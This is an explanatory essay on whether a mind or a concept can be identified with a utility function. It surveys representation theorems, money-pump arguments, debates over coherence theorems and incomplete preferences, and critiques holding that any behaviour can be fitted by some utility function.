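# Is a mind a utility function? The claim, and the objections to treating every concept as one

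## What it would mean for a mind to be a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that someone prefers. Economists and decision theorists use these functions to describe choice, and computer scientists use them to set objectives for machines. Some writers on rational agency talk as if the function were the agent, so that anyone who knew how a mind scores outcomes would know everything about it. A parallel idea is that concepts, such as *chair* or *danger*, are functions of the same form.

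The meaning of "utility" has changed. For William Stanley Jevons, writing in 1871, it meant satisfaction that a person feels and compares by introspection. The philosopher Don Ross (2012), in *The Economic Agent*, credits John Hicks, R. G. D. Allen and Paul Samuelson with removing feelings from the concept in the 1930s and 1940s. Samuelson's functions described what people do or would do, and he disclaimed any professional interest in the psychology behind it. The claim that a mind is a utility function therefore needs a good deal more argument if the function only summarises behaviour, as Samuelson's did, than if utility is at least a part of mental life, as it was for Jevons.

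### Preferences, beliefs and policies

A preference is a comparison between alternatives. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* describes the simple model of choice that economists start from. A person ranks several foods, a constraint rules out one of them, such as bread, and the person chooses the highest-ranked food that remains. Philosophers still dispute whether such a ranking is a state of the person's mind or a separate theoretical concept that belongs to economics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences.

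Let X be a set of alternatives. A utility function U assigns a real number to each member of X. It represents a person's preferences if, for any x and y in X, the person ranks x at least as high as y exactly when U(x) ≥ U(y). Such a function exists only if the preferences meet certain conditions, such as not being circular. When nothing is uncertain, only the order of the numbers matters, so a preference for soup over salad could be represented by 2 and 1 or by 200 and 7.

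Gambles require more than an order. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the person does a, and the sum runs over all outcomes. *The Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on this way of deciding, gives an example about travel insurance. The insurance costs $10 and would refund a $500 airfare, and the traveller puts the chance of needing it at about 1%. The expected refund is 1% of $500, or $5, so the traveller should not pay $10 for the insurance, assuming that utility rises in proportion to money.

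The traveller's 1% is a belief. Decision theorists usually let beliefs come in degrees, although in ordinary speech people either believe something or don't. *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* describes a formalism in which a person's whole state of belief is a function that assigns each proposition a number from 0 (certain disbelief) to 1 (certain belief).

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each history of observations. For example, a simple robot vacuum cleaner might have two sensor readings, *clear* and *bump*, and two actions, *forward* and *turn*. Its entire policy is to go forward when the reading is *clear* and turn when it is *bump*. This policy depends only on the latest reading, and two readings and two actions allow just four such policies. The robot stores no map of the room, no probabilities and no scores for clean or dirty floors.

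Finally, a concept is a mental representation that a mind uses to sort, recognise and reason about things. The view that concepts are mental representations is the default in cognitive science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on concepts. On this view, the belief that Dave is taller than Cathy contains the concepts of Dave, Cathy and *taller*, much as a sentence contains words.

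### The three-part agent

*Ground of Agency/Mindness* lists three parts of an ideal agent in standard decision theory: probabilistic beliefs, a utility function over states of the world or whole courses of events, and a decision rule that turns the beliefs and utility function into action. A companion essay, *Core of Mindness*, reserves "mind" for roughly the computation an agent carries out in service of its goal. In that usage, the mind is the computation, and the utility function specifies the goal it serves.

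Suppose three travellers in the insurance example have the same utility function. Ana puts the chance of needing the refund at 1%, maximises expected utility, and declines the insurance. Ben follows the same rule but puts the chance at 3%, which makes his expected refund $15, so he buys. Carla agrees with Ana about the 1%, but her rule is to choose the act whose worst outcome is least bad. She also buys, because the most she can lose is $10 with insurance and $500 without it. The claim that a mind is a utility function leaves out the beliefs and the decision rule, and a utility function without them does not determine which act to choose.

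Agents that all maximise expected utility can still follow different decision rules. Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it would cause, while evidential decision theorists judge it by what it is evidence for. The two rules can recommend different acts when an act and an outcome share a common cause.

The boundary between beliefs and utilities is less firm than this picture suggests. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* relays an observation by Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the same forum: if a probability function and a utility function together represent some set of preferences, then two probability functions can represent it as well, and one can mix those two until neither is clearly "the beliefs" or "the values". This is a problem for anyone who thinks beliefs and values are sharply separated, but it doesn't support using a utility function alone, since the mixture still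 takes two functions.

The three parts also formalise one intuition, that an agent is something that effectively tries to get a lot of something. *Ground of Agency/Mindness* mentions other starting points, such as a being that acts on reasons, a system that maintains itself through change, and a thing that can think, understand and learn.

### Three claims about minds

The **identity claim** is that a mind is a utility function and nothing more. If this were true, two minds with the same function would be mentally identical, and no mind could survive a change in its function. Ana and Ben seem to be a counterexample, because they share a function but disagree about the world. Ross offers another from general equilibrium theory, which models all the markets in an economy together. The theory requires participants who can rank every state of the world and never change their ranking. If such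 a participant is its utility function, then a new function means a new participant, and Ross concludes that we should not identify these participants with people. He also points out that economists ascribe utility functions to firms, households and countries, which few people would say have minds. A defender of the identity claim would have to show that the function contains a mind's beliefs, memories and perceptions, or that these were never part of the mind.

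The much weaker **representation claim** says that one can describe a mind's behaviour as maximising some utility function, even if nothing inside the mind corresponds to that description. The forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* separates four hypotheses that people conflate. Two are about artificial intelligence: that the first system of human-level generality will behave as if it maximised a utility function, and that systems well beyond human level will do so increasingly. The other two are about people: that utility functions are often a useful model of human preferences, and that a given person's values would converge on some utility function with enough time and resources for reflection. One commenter there distinguishes a function that is an actual component of a system from one that exists only in an observer's "as if" description. The robot vacuum has no such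 component, so only the "as if" description applies to it.

Behaviour would support the representation claim if it followed one ranking across many choices, so that a function fitted to some of them predicted the rest. Circular preferences would count against it, because no three numbers can represent the preferences of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. However, whether behaviour fits the claim depends on what the function may assign numbers to, and critics argue that with enough freedom in choosing this, any behaviour fits.

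The **specification claim** applies only to ideal reasoners. If rationality dictated both what to believe on given evidence and how to decide, two perfect reasoners with the same evidence could differ only in what they wanted, and specifying the utility function would settle everything else that matters about the mind. The claim grants that minds have beliefs but denies that those beliefs can vary independently. A proof that rationality permits just one set of starting probabilities and one decision rule would establish the claim, while a second permissible candidate for either would count against it. *Core of Mindness* treats the choice of decision theory as a free parameter of the agent, which, if correct, means that the utility function does not settle everything.

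### How writers have stated the idea

The best-known image of a mind organised around its utility function comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he describes how he came to see intelligence as one kind of "optimization process", which confines the future to a narrow region of what is possible. He generalised from human intelligence, natural selection and a device in a story he was writing, a purely physical effect that constrained outcomes without thought. He writes that talk of goals had misled him, because people who imagine a goal also imagine something that wants it. In his new picture, an optimiser takes in sensory information and sends out motor instructions, using a model that links possible actions to possible outcomes and a utility function over those outcomes. Given the corresponding function, the optimiser would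 "steer the future anywhere".

The passage is, if anything, closer to the specification claim than to the identity claim, because the utility function varies while the rest of the machine stays the same. The rest includes a model of actions and outcomes and the machinery that acts on that model. The passage can sound like the identity claim because the utility function is the interchangeable part.

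A commenter called Roko objected on the same page that not every mind is an optimisation process, and that his own was not. He added that he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become utility maximisers, and that the simplicity of a formalism is no reason to build a utility maximiser. Another commenter made the converse point that some optimisation processes do not deserve to be called minds. Natural selection, one of Yudkowsky's three cases, is an obvious candidate.

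Roko was challenged to give an example of a mind that does not maximise utility. He described a toy universe with two states, A and B, and a program that outputs A, then B, repeatedly. A commenter called Shane replied with a function that gives 1 to this alternating sequence and 0 to everything else. Roko answered that he had meant functions over states of the universe, and that every agent is trivially a utility maximiser over whole histories. His example does pose a problem for functions over states. If A scores higher than B, the program should stay in A, and if B scores higher, it should stay in B. If the scores are equal, the program may alternate, but any other sequence would do equally well.

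Yudkowsky joined the discussion and conceded much of this. He wrote that not all minds are good optimisers, and that he thought it should be obvious he did not regard humans as expected utility maximisers. So he did not hold that a mind is a utility function, at least for human minds.

A bolder slogan is the title of a teaching essay, *Everything is Utility Maximization*, which presents intelligence as utility maximisation under uncertainty and sorts the topics of an AI course under that heading, from route-finding algorithms to machine learning. The central formula in the essay is the Bellman equation, which gives the value V of being in a state s:

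V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

R is the immediate reward for taking action a, γ is the discount on future rewards, and P is the probability of arriving in each next state s′. This line contains all three parts of the standard agent, with R as the utilities, P as the beliefs, and taking the maximum as the decision rule. The essay also separates a system's capability from the function it optimises, so a more intelligent system is better at optimising whatever function it has. If a mind were its utility function, there would be no separate system to become more intelligent.

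Textbook-style definitions follow the same pattern. *Agent*, a forum encyclopedia entry by Kaj_Sotala, Alex_Altair and Ruby, defines a rational agent as an entity that *has* a utility function, and also lists its beliefs, its evaluation of consequences and its actions. The course slides *Utilities and rationality* define a rational agent as one that chooses actions to maximise expected utility "given its knowledge". An opposing post, *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, grants that an enormously complex utility function could in principle model a person's preferences, and disputes only that this is a useful way to think about people.

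It is hard to find an outright claim in reputable work that a mind is nothing more than a utility function. The closest is a description by a critic, the economist John B. Davis, who writes in *Identity, Capabilities, and Changing Economics* that economics brought in the notion of identity by making a person's individual identity their utility function. He rejects the idea, arguing that an account of people as made up only of preferences cannot explain how they choose and act freely. People who find utility functions illuminating mostly hold the representation claim or something close to the specification claim.

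### Three claims about concepts

The claim that every concept is a utility function is also ambiguous. It may mean that a concept has the same mathematical form as a utility function, taking in an item and returning a number. A concept of *bird* might return 0.95 for a robin and 0.6 for a penguin. Graded judgements of how well things fit a category would support this reading, and evidence that concepts do things no single number can do would count against it. Even if true, it may be a weak claim, because a thermometer also returns a number for each state of a room. A utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes that someone prefers, whereas a devastating earthquake scores high on *earthquake* without anybody preferring it.

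A more modest proposal is that goals shape concepts. Cooks group tomatoes with vegetables and botanists group them with fruits, plausibly because they classify for different purposes. One can test the proposal by giving people different aims and seeing whether they come to sort the same objects differently. If they don't, the proposal fails. If they do, the result shows that goals influence concepts, but not that a concept is a ranking of outcomes.

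Alternatively, a concept might itself be a goal, so that having the concept means aiming at something. *Health* and *success* are easy to read this way. *Poison* is harder, because a poisoner and a doctor who treats the victims can share the concept but want opposite things. A defender would need to find an aim shared by everyone who has the concept. The obvious candidate is classifying things correctly, but that aim doesn't distinguish *poison* from any other concept until one specifies what counts as a poison.

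## Theorems that derive a utility function from consistent preferences

The representation claim, that some utility function describes a mind's behaviour, gets most of its mathematical support from representation theorems. Under each theorem, if the way someone ranks alternatives meets certain conditions, called axioms, then a utility function describes that ranking. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known one in the 1940s.

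### The four axioms

The theorem is about preferences between gambles. A gamble gives each outcome a probability, and a sure thing is a gamble with only one possible outcome. X ≿ Y means that a person ranks X at least as high as Y. If Y ≿ X holds as well, the person is indifferent (X ~ Y), and if it doesn't, the person strictly prefers X (X ≻ Y). The expression pX + (1 − p)Y stands for a gamble that yields X with probability p and Y otherwise. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the axioms in roughly this form:

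- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles. For all X and Y, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X.
- Transitivity: rankings carry over. If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't disturb a preference between them. If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for every p between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.

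A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the person ranks all gambles by the expected value of some utility function.

One can build such a function by hand. Suppose Maya prefers a week in Athens (A) to a week in Bergen (B), and Bergen to a week in Cardiff (C). She is indifferent between Bergen and a gamble with a 70% chance of Athens and a 30% chance of Cardiff. The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so we can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Since Maya is indifferent between the gamble and Bergen, u(B) = 0.7.

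These three numbers determine how she ranks every other gamble over the three cities. Take a gamble with a 30% chance of Athens, 50% of Bergen and 20% of Cardiff. Given the axioms, Maya won't mind swapping the Bergen part for the 70:30 gamble she considers equally good. She then has a 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65 chance of Athens and a 0.35 chance of Cardiff. That is worse than the 70% chance of Athens that she treats as equal to Bergen, so she should prefer a certain week in Bergen. The same substitution turns any gamble over these cities into a single chance of Athens, which is the gamble's expected utility.

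The numbers 15, 12 and 5 describe the same preferences. They come from multiplying 1, 0.7 and 0 by 10 and adding 5. Since the probabilities in a gamble add up to 1, its expected utility changes in the same way:

EU′(X) = 10 × EU(X) + 5

The 70:30 gamble is now worth 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12, the same as Bergen, and the three-way gamble is worth 11.5, still less than Bergen. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant is called a positive affine transformation. No other change preserves every preference between gambles. For example, squaring the original numbers gives 1, 0.49 and 0, which keeps the cities in order. But the 70:30 gamble would still be worth 0.7, so it would now be preferred to Bergen, which would be worth only 0.49.

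So there is no fact about whether Maya's utility for Athens is really 1 or 15. Her preferences do fix the ratios between differences in utility. On both scales, the gap between Athens and Bergen is three-sevenths of the gap between Bergen and Cardiff.

### What Savage added

Maya's gambles had stated probabilities. Few real choices do, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't explain where a person's probabilities come from. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that derives both a person's probabilities and their utility function from their preferences.

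We can infer a person's probabilities from her preferences between bets. Suppose Maya would rather have a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow than one that pays $100 if her train is late. Since the prize is the same, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. If she is indifferent between the rain ticket and one that pays $100 if someone draws a red ball from an urn where six of the ten balls are red, her probability of rain is 60%. Savage's axioms ensure that comparisons like these fit together into one probability function.

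The theorem therefore gives both a probability function P and a utility function U, and the person ranks acts by the expected utility calculated from them. Ana and Ben, the travellers who valued the insurance refund equally but put the chance of needing it at 1% and 3%, would have the same U but different P. Anyone who cites Savage to support the claim that a mind is a utility function has to explain why the mind doesn't also include P. The pair is unique only if a prize is worth the same to the person whatever else happens. Otherwise, different probabilities can fit the same preferences if the utilities are adjusted to compensate.

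### Money pumps

The theorems don't show that anybody satisfies the axioms or ought to. The usual argument for obeying them is that violating them can lead to bad choices. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) describes the general form of this argument, which infers that a state of mind is irrational because it leads to choices with some undesirable feature. A Dutch book, for example, is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and someone can be talked into one if their degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. A money pump is a series of trades that similarly leaves someone with badly structured preferences worse off.

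Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) illustrates this with a job negotiation in 1955. A candidate holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (A). The alternatives are an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only a little money, but prefers C to A because C pays a lot more. The candidate therefore pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now has the original contract again, has lost $60, and is willing to repeat the same trades.

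A candidate who knows the dean's plan can escape by taking C and refusing further swaps, having foreseen that the next one would lead back to paying for A. Gustafsson therefore constructs a pump that works on people with foresight. In the dean's office, it would go like this:

1. The dean offers to end the negotiation at once, with the candidate keeping A and paying $20.
2. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B for free.
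3. If the candidate refuses again, the dean offers C for free. A third refusal leaves the candidate with A at no cost.

The candidate reasons backwards from the third offer, where they would take C because they prefer it to A. Refusing the second offer therefore means ending up with C, so they would accept B. Refusing the first offer means ending up with B, and they would rather have A, even after paying $20. So the candidate pays $20 for a contract they could have had for free by refusing all three offers. Since the payment ends the negotiation, the argument doesn't depend on assumptions about how someone would behave after making an irrational choice.

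The money-pump argument does need other assumptions, including that anyone with a strict preference would pay at least a small amount to satisfy it, and that only the options still open matter to a choice, not those already passed up. An opponent can also insist that "A, when I could have had it for free" is a different outcome from A, but redescribing outcomes this freely also makes trivial utility functions possible. Gustafsson thinks money pumps support the other axioms too, except for continuity, for which he finds only something close to a money pump.

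### Are there any coherence theorems?

Writers on AI safety have gone further, claiming that there are "coherence theorems" showing that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. A dominated strategy is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about, and better in none. These writers conclude that sufficiently advanced AI systems would maximise expected utility, because such systems would avoid dominated strategies. Thornley traces the claim about coherence theorems to a 2007 paper by Omohundro and argues that no such theorems exist.

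He notes that three of the theorems people cite, the representation theorems of Von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey, make no reference to dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain only a person's beliefs. Cox's theorem is also about beliefs, and shows that degrees of belief meeting certain conditions have the structure of probabilities. The complete class theorem comes closest to linking the avoidance of dominated strategies to expected utility. Under this theorem, a policy avoids strict domination exactly when it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

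In the comments on Thornley's post, Shah, who has also written on these arguments, replied with a small theorem. Suppose an agent puts a price on every move from one possible world to another, and never pays a positive total for a series of moves that ends where it began. If it would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, then it must demand payment to go from 3 back to 1. Otherwise, the three moves would form a money pump. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem but pointed out that it only rules out cycles. An agent can avoid cycles and still fail to maximise expected utility.

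Part of the disagreement is over the definition of "coherence theorem". Shah accepted that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, but he found the definition odd because people routinely leave out some assumptions when they describe a theorem in English. Another commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* said one could equally claim that there are no voting impossibility theorems, because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold. Thornley answered that he was using the term as earlier writers had. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the disputed claim more precisely and proves that it is false in general.

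Thornley and Shah largely agree on the substance. Both accept that an agent with complete and transitive preferences risks following dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility. The dispute is therefore about completeness, especially because Gustafsson assumes it in all his money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity.

### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is not a trivial assumption, even though a person offered two things has to choose something, because someone can lack a preference in two ways. One is indifference, as in Thornley's example of a choice between two pots of ten dollar bills. If one bill is added to either pot, the person prefers that pot. The other is a preferential gap, as in his example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who can't choose between these may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with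 a dollar. No utility function can represent this gap, because if the album had the same utility as the egg both with and without the dollar, the dollar would be worth nothing.

Gaps seem to make a person vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose the person owns the egg and the dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against a preference, yet the person has lost a dollar. Thornley replies that the person can avoid this by never choosing anything they consider strictly worse than an option they turned down earlier. They would refuse the egg alone because they had already given up the egg with the dollar, and keeping the album also goes against no preference. He argues that this policy defeats every money pump for completeness, provided the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own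 later choices.

The policy does make the person's choice depend on past options, which Gustafsson's assumption about open options rules out. He argues that people who escape money pumps by sticking to a plan run into other problems. That objection is strong when the plan requires acting against a preference, as it would for the job candidate, but the owner of the album has no preference to override. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires completeness. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, holds that it doesn't, while *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) argues that it does.

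### Agents made of several utility functions

If one utility function can't represent a gap, several might. John Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, imagines someone who likes both pepperoni and mushrooms on pizza, prefers either to plain cheese, and prefers both together to either alone. Faced with a choice between pepperoni and mushroom, this person keeps whichever they already have. Wentworth models them as a committee of two "subagents", one of which scores pizzas for pepperoni and the other for mushrooms:

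| Pizza | Pepperoni score | Mushroom score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The committee accepts a trade only if neither score falls. It will trade cheese for anything else but will never trade between pepperoni and mushroom. Wentworth shows that such a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, and that it needs only finitely many members if there are finitely many options.

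A committee can also represent preferences that depend on the past. Someone might prefer New York to Boston when arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York when arriving from Philadelphia. Wentworth treats "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as separate states, with no preference between them because the person can't move from one to the other. He thinks financial markets work like this. Nobody can easily extract free money from a market, but its demands depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which depends on the market's history. So the market has no utility function, even if each trader does.

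Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. The argument that persuaded him, which he credits to someone called Nate, appears in Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Two people, John and David, share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. John gets a utility of 2 from mushroom, 3 from pepperoni and 1 from anchovy. David gets 1 from mushroom, 2 from pepperoni and 3 from anchovy. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore miss the route from mushroom through anchovy to pepperoni, which would leave each of them 1 better off.

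John and David can solve this with a contract in which John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. One of these offers might come up more often than the other, so they waive each veto with a probability chosen to leave the overall chance of anchovy unchanged. The only effect is to turn some mushroom pizzas into pepperoni ones. Once both vetoes are gone, the pair ranks every topping in a single order, which a utility function can represent. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps of this kind have an incentive to close them. They list as weaknesses their assumptions that John and David have the same beliefs about future offers, and that the two ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract.

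Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, disputes the conclusion. His agents choose whole plans instead of judging one trade at a time, and they reject any plan that is strictly worse than another they could have followed. He proves that such agents never foreseeably make themselves worse off, even under uncertainty, and that their preferences can stay incomplete.

One worry is that an agent like this would gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, one can predict where it will end up, but it was free to choose either at the start. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this only moves the problem to the beginning, because the agent commits to one way of filling the gaps in its preferences as soon as it picks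 a plan.

The two results are less opposed than they look. John and David lose out because they veto trades one at a time, and an agent that planned the whole route to pepperoni would not need a contract. Whether an agent that plans this well still has gaps in its preferences, in any sense that affects its behaviour, is disputed. Either way, a committee is a poor model for the claim that a mind is a utility function, because it consists of several utility functions and a voting rule. A different rule, such as majority voting among three members, could produce different choices from the same functions.

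### Does coherence lead to goals?

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, argued that satisfying all the axioms doesn't imply that an agent pursues goals in the ordinary sense, for instance by gathering resources and working towards similar ends in different situations. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximising a utility function doesn't by itself make an agent goal-directed. His standard example is a creature that twitches on the ground, which maximises a trivial utility function that favours exactly those twitches. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a critical response, accepts the logic but holds that Shah misses an important connection between the axioms and goals.

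Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also accepts the logic but thinks it addresses the wrong question. Coherence could make some behaviour much more likely without ruling any out. Whether an agent is coherent also depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, not only on whether an observer can find a function that fits its behaviour.

She describes an assistant program that offers $5 a week for a gym membership, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by accepting evening-only access. It now pays $6 for a membership without morning classes, though it first offered $5. An observer could suppose that it wanted this exact sequence of deals. But if the program wants its user to have a good membership and to keep their money, and weighs these aims differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards and has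 a reason to change.

Grace identifies three ways such a pressure could work: agents might reform themselves, designers or selection processes might make them more coherent, or coherent agents might outcompete the rest. She expects the result to resemble the original agent with fewer internal conflicts. An agent that is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten or fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a desire for one particular sequence of trades. It would also waste less, so it would pursue its aims more effectively and therefore look more goal-directed.

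Grace offers these as plausible hypotheses, and her own evidence suggests that the pressure towards coherence may be weak. Humans still violate the axioms in experiments, after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution and culture. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also points out that maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable, so an agent with limited resources might do better not to try. Shah's argument holds as a point of logic. Grace's is a reasonable but untested prediction about agents that already have something like preferences and some means of correcting them, neither of which the theorems provide.

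The theorems don't show what produces a set of preferences either. For example, two programs might choose between gambles on Maya's behalf. One stores the numbers 1, 0.7 and 0 and calculates expected utilities. The other looks up her answer in an enormous table of paired gambles, without storing utilities or calculating anything. If both always choose as she would, the same utility function represents Maya and both programs, although only one program contains it. The theorems prove that a utility function can describe preferences of a certain kind, which supports the representation claim for any agent that has such preferences. They can't establish the identity claim, because they don't specify what the agent is made of.

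## A utility function for any behaviour, and the charge that the claim cannot be tested

The representation theorems begin with preferences that satisfy certain axioms. One can also begin with behaviour and write a utility function for it afterwards. This works for any behaviour, including that of Shah's twitching creature, so no observation could contradict the claim that a mind maximises some utility function. Critics conclude that the claim can't be tested and explains nothing.

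### Dewey's proof

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) discusses agents he calls O-maximisers, which choose actions to maximise the expected utility of their whole history of actions and observations. In a draft of the paper, which Welch and Tyler (2011) debated in an online group that April, he says he wanted to find a behaviour that all O-maximisers share, as he had found for agents that maximise a reward signal. He couldn't, because every agent can be rewritten as an O-maximiser.

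The proof takes any agent and describes it by its policy, A, which gives an action for each history. Let hₙ be everything that has happened before step n, and let yₙ be the action at step n. Dewey defines a utility function over histories:

U = 1 if yₙ = A(hₙ) at every step n, and U = 0 otherwise

An O-maximiser with this function is certain of a utility of 1 as long as it does what the original agent would do. A single different action would permanently reduce its utility to 0, so the O-maximiser copies the original agent at every step.

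The O-maximiser's beliefs don't affect this calculation. Dewey's function scores the actions themselves and already contains the whole policy, so a difference in belief like the one between Ana and Ben would not change the result.

The proof covers agents that always act the same way given the same history. If an agent tosses a coin to choose between two actions, one could write a function that assigns a utility of 1 to both actions. But that function would fit an agent that always chose the first action just as well.

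### Tyler's wrapper and the sharpshooter

Tim Tyler had already made a similar argument in forum comments on *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*. His version starts with any model of an agent, M, and wraps a few extra steps around it:

1. Give M its observations and note which action it selects.
2. List all the actions available at that moment, and assign a utility of 1 to M's choice and 0 to the others.
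3. Perform the action with the highest utility.

The wrapped model behaves exactly like M, and it does select the action with the highest utility.

One critic called this a "Texas Sharpshooter" fallacy, after the man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes. The critic argued that if we can calculate a utility only after we know the action, that utility can't have been used to choose the action. Tyler answered that the procedure wasn't circular because he was converting an existing model. The critic replied that a car with a hamburger stuck to it is not a hamburger-based car. On this view, M chooses the action in its own way, and someone attaches the utility afterwards as a label. Tyler insisted that the labelling matters, because without it the wrapped model wouldn't be a utility maximiser and wouldn't prove his point.

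Tyler is right that the construction isn't circular. If M predicts what a person will do tomorrow, so does the wrapped model. But all the wrapped model's predictions come from M, so their success is evidence for M and not for the idea that the person maximises utility. A function built only from a record of past behaviour predicts nothing, so the sharpshooter charge applies to it in full.

Tyler also defended utility functions as a universal modelling tool. He pointed out that computers can model bridges even though a bridge contains no bits, and argued that utility functions can likewise model any agent whose behaviour a computer could reproduce. Another commenter thought this universality was the problem. Enough crystal spheres can reproduce the motions of the planets, he argued, but the description takes far more information than Newton's. He expected that describing people with utility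 functions would also take far more information than describing their interests and what they will tolerate.

### What the claim excludes for a robot vacuum

The robot vacuum has two readings and two actions, so it could follow any of four policies. Each policy maximises a trivial utility function that gives 1 to the actions in that policy and 0 to the others. The function for the policy the vacuum actually follows gives 1 to going forward after *clear* and to turning after *bump*. The claim that the vacuum maximises some utility function therefore rules out none of the four policies.

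Watching the vacuum doesn't help much either. If it goes forward after *clear*, two policies are still possible, and they differ in what it will do after *bump*.

Now suppose that the vacuum is in a cupboard so small that going forward always leads to a bump and turning always leads to a clear reading. Suppose also that its utility function may depend only on the next reading, and must score one reading strictly higher than the other. There are just two such preferences, and each allows one policy:

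| Policy | After *clear* | After *bump* | Resulting readings | Preference that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always turn | turn | turn | all *clear* | *clear* over *bump* |
| Always forward | forward | forward | all *bump* | *bump* over *clear* |
| The vacuum's own | forward | turn | alternating | none |
| The reverse | turn | forward | the first reading, repeated | none |

The restricted claim is false for the vacuum, which gives up a clear reading for a bump and then gives up the bump for a clear reading. The claim also makes predictions we can check. If a different robot turns after *clear*, the restricted claim implies that it will turn after *bump* too.

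If we relax either restriction, utility functions can again fit all four policies. If we permit indifference, a function that gives both readings the same score fits all of them. If we let the function depend on the last reading as well as the next one, the vacuum's own policy maximises a function that favours a change in reading, and the reverse policy maximises one that favours no change. These functions don't take actions as inputs, but in this cupboard each pair of readings is enough to identify the action between them.

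A utility function should be allowed to depend on the past, though. One commenter described to Tyler an agent that chooses A from A or B, B from B or C, and C from C or A. No scores for A, B and C alone can represent these choices. Scores for each combination of offer and choice can, but as the commenter noted, they just encode the decision procedure. Tyler replied that a utility function has to take account of perceptions and memories. Otherwise it couldn't represent even someone who has just eaten a peanut butter sandwich and would like jam next. That also seems right. A function needs a broad set of inputs to represent ordinary preferences like this one, but the claim excludes less as that set grows.

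Reinforcement learning, the study of machines that learn from numerical rewards, has its own version of the claim. According to the reward hypothesis, we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023) examines this formally and reaches a qualified answer. In the cupboard example, assigning a reward to each reading rules out the vacuum's own policy, while assigning one to each combination of reading and action permits it.

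### Requiring the function to be simple

One could require a utility function to be simpler than the policy it explains, instead of limiting what the function can be about. Dewey's function fails the simplicity requirement because its definition includes the agent's entire policy.

In the essay *Consequentialists*, Udell uses this idea to explain why Yudkowsky considers von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem so important. Udell thinks other people dismiss the theorem mainly because it seems to apply to any physical object, since even a rock maximises a function that favours exactly what the rock has done. He proposes weighting utility functions by their simplicity, and calling something an agent to the extent that simple functions predict its behaviour. A rock does nothing to keep a $100 bill placed on it, although money would help with almost any goal, so a function that fits the rock has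 to refer to something as contrived as the precise sequence of the rock's movements.

Udell admits he has no exact definition of simplicity, but he argues that other useful theories have the same gap. Bayesian reasoning, for example, requires starting probabilities, and sufficiently strange ones will prevent a reasoner from ever learning the truth. People use it anyway because reasonable starting probabilities are easy to find.

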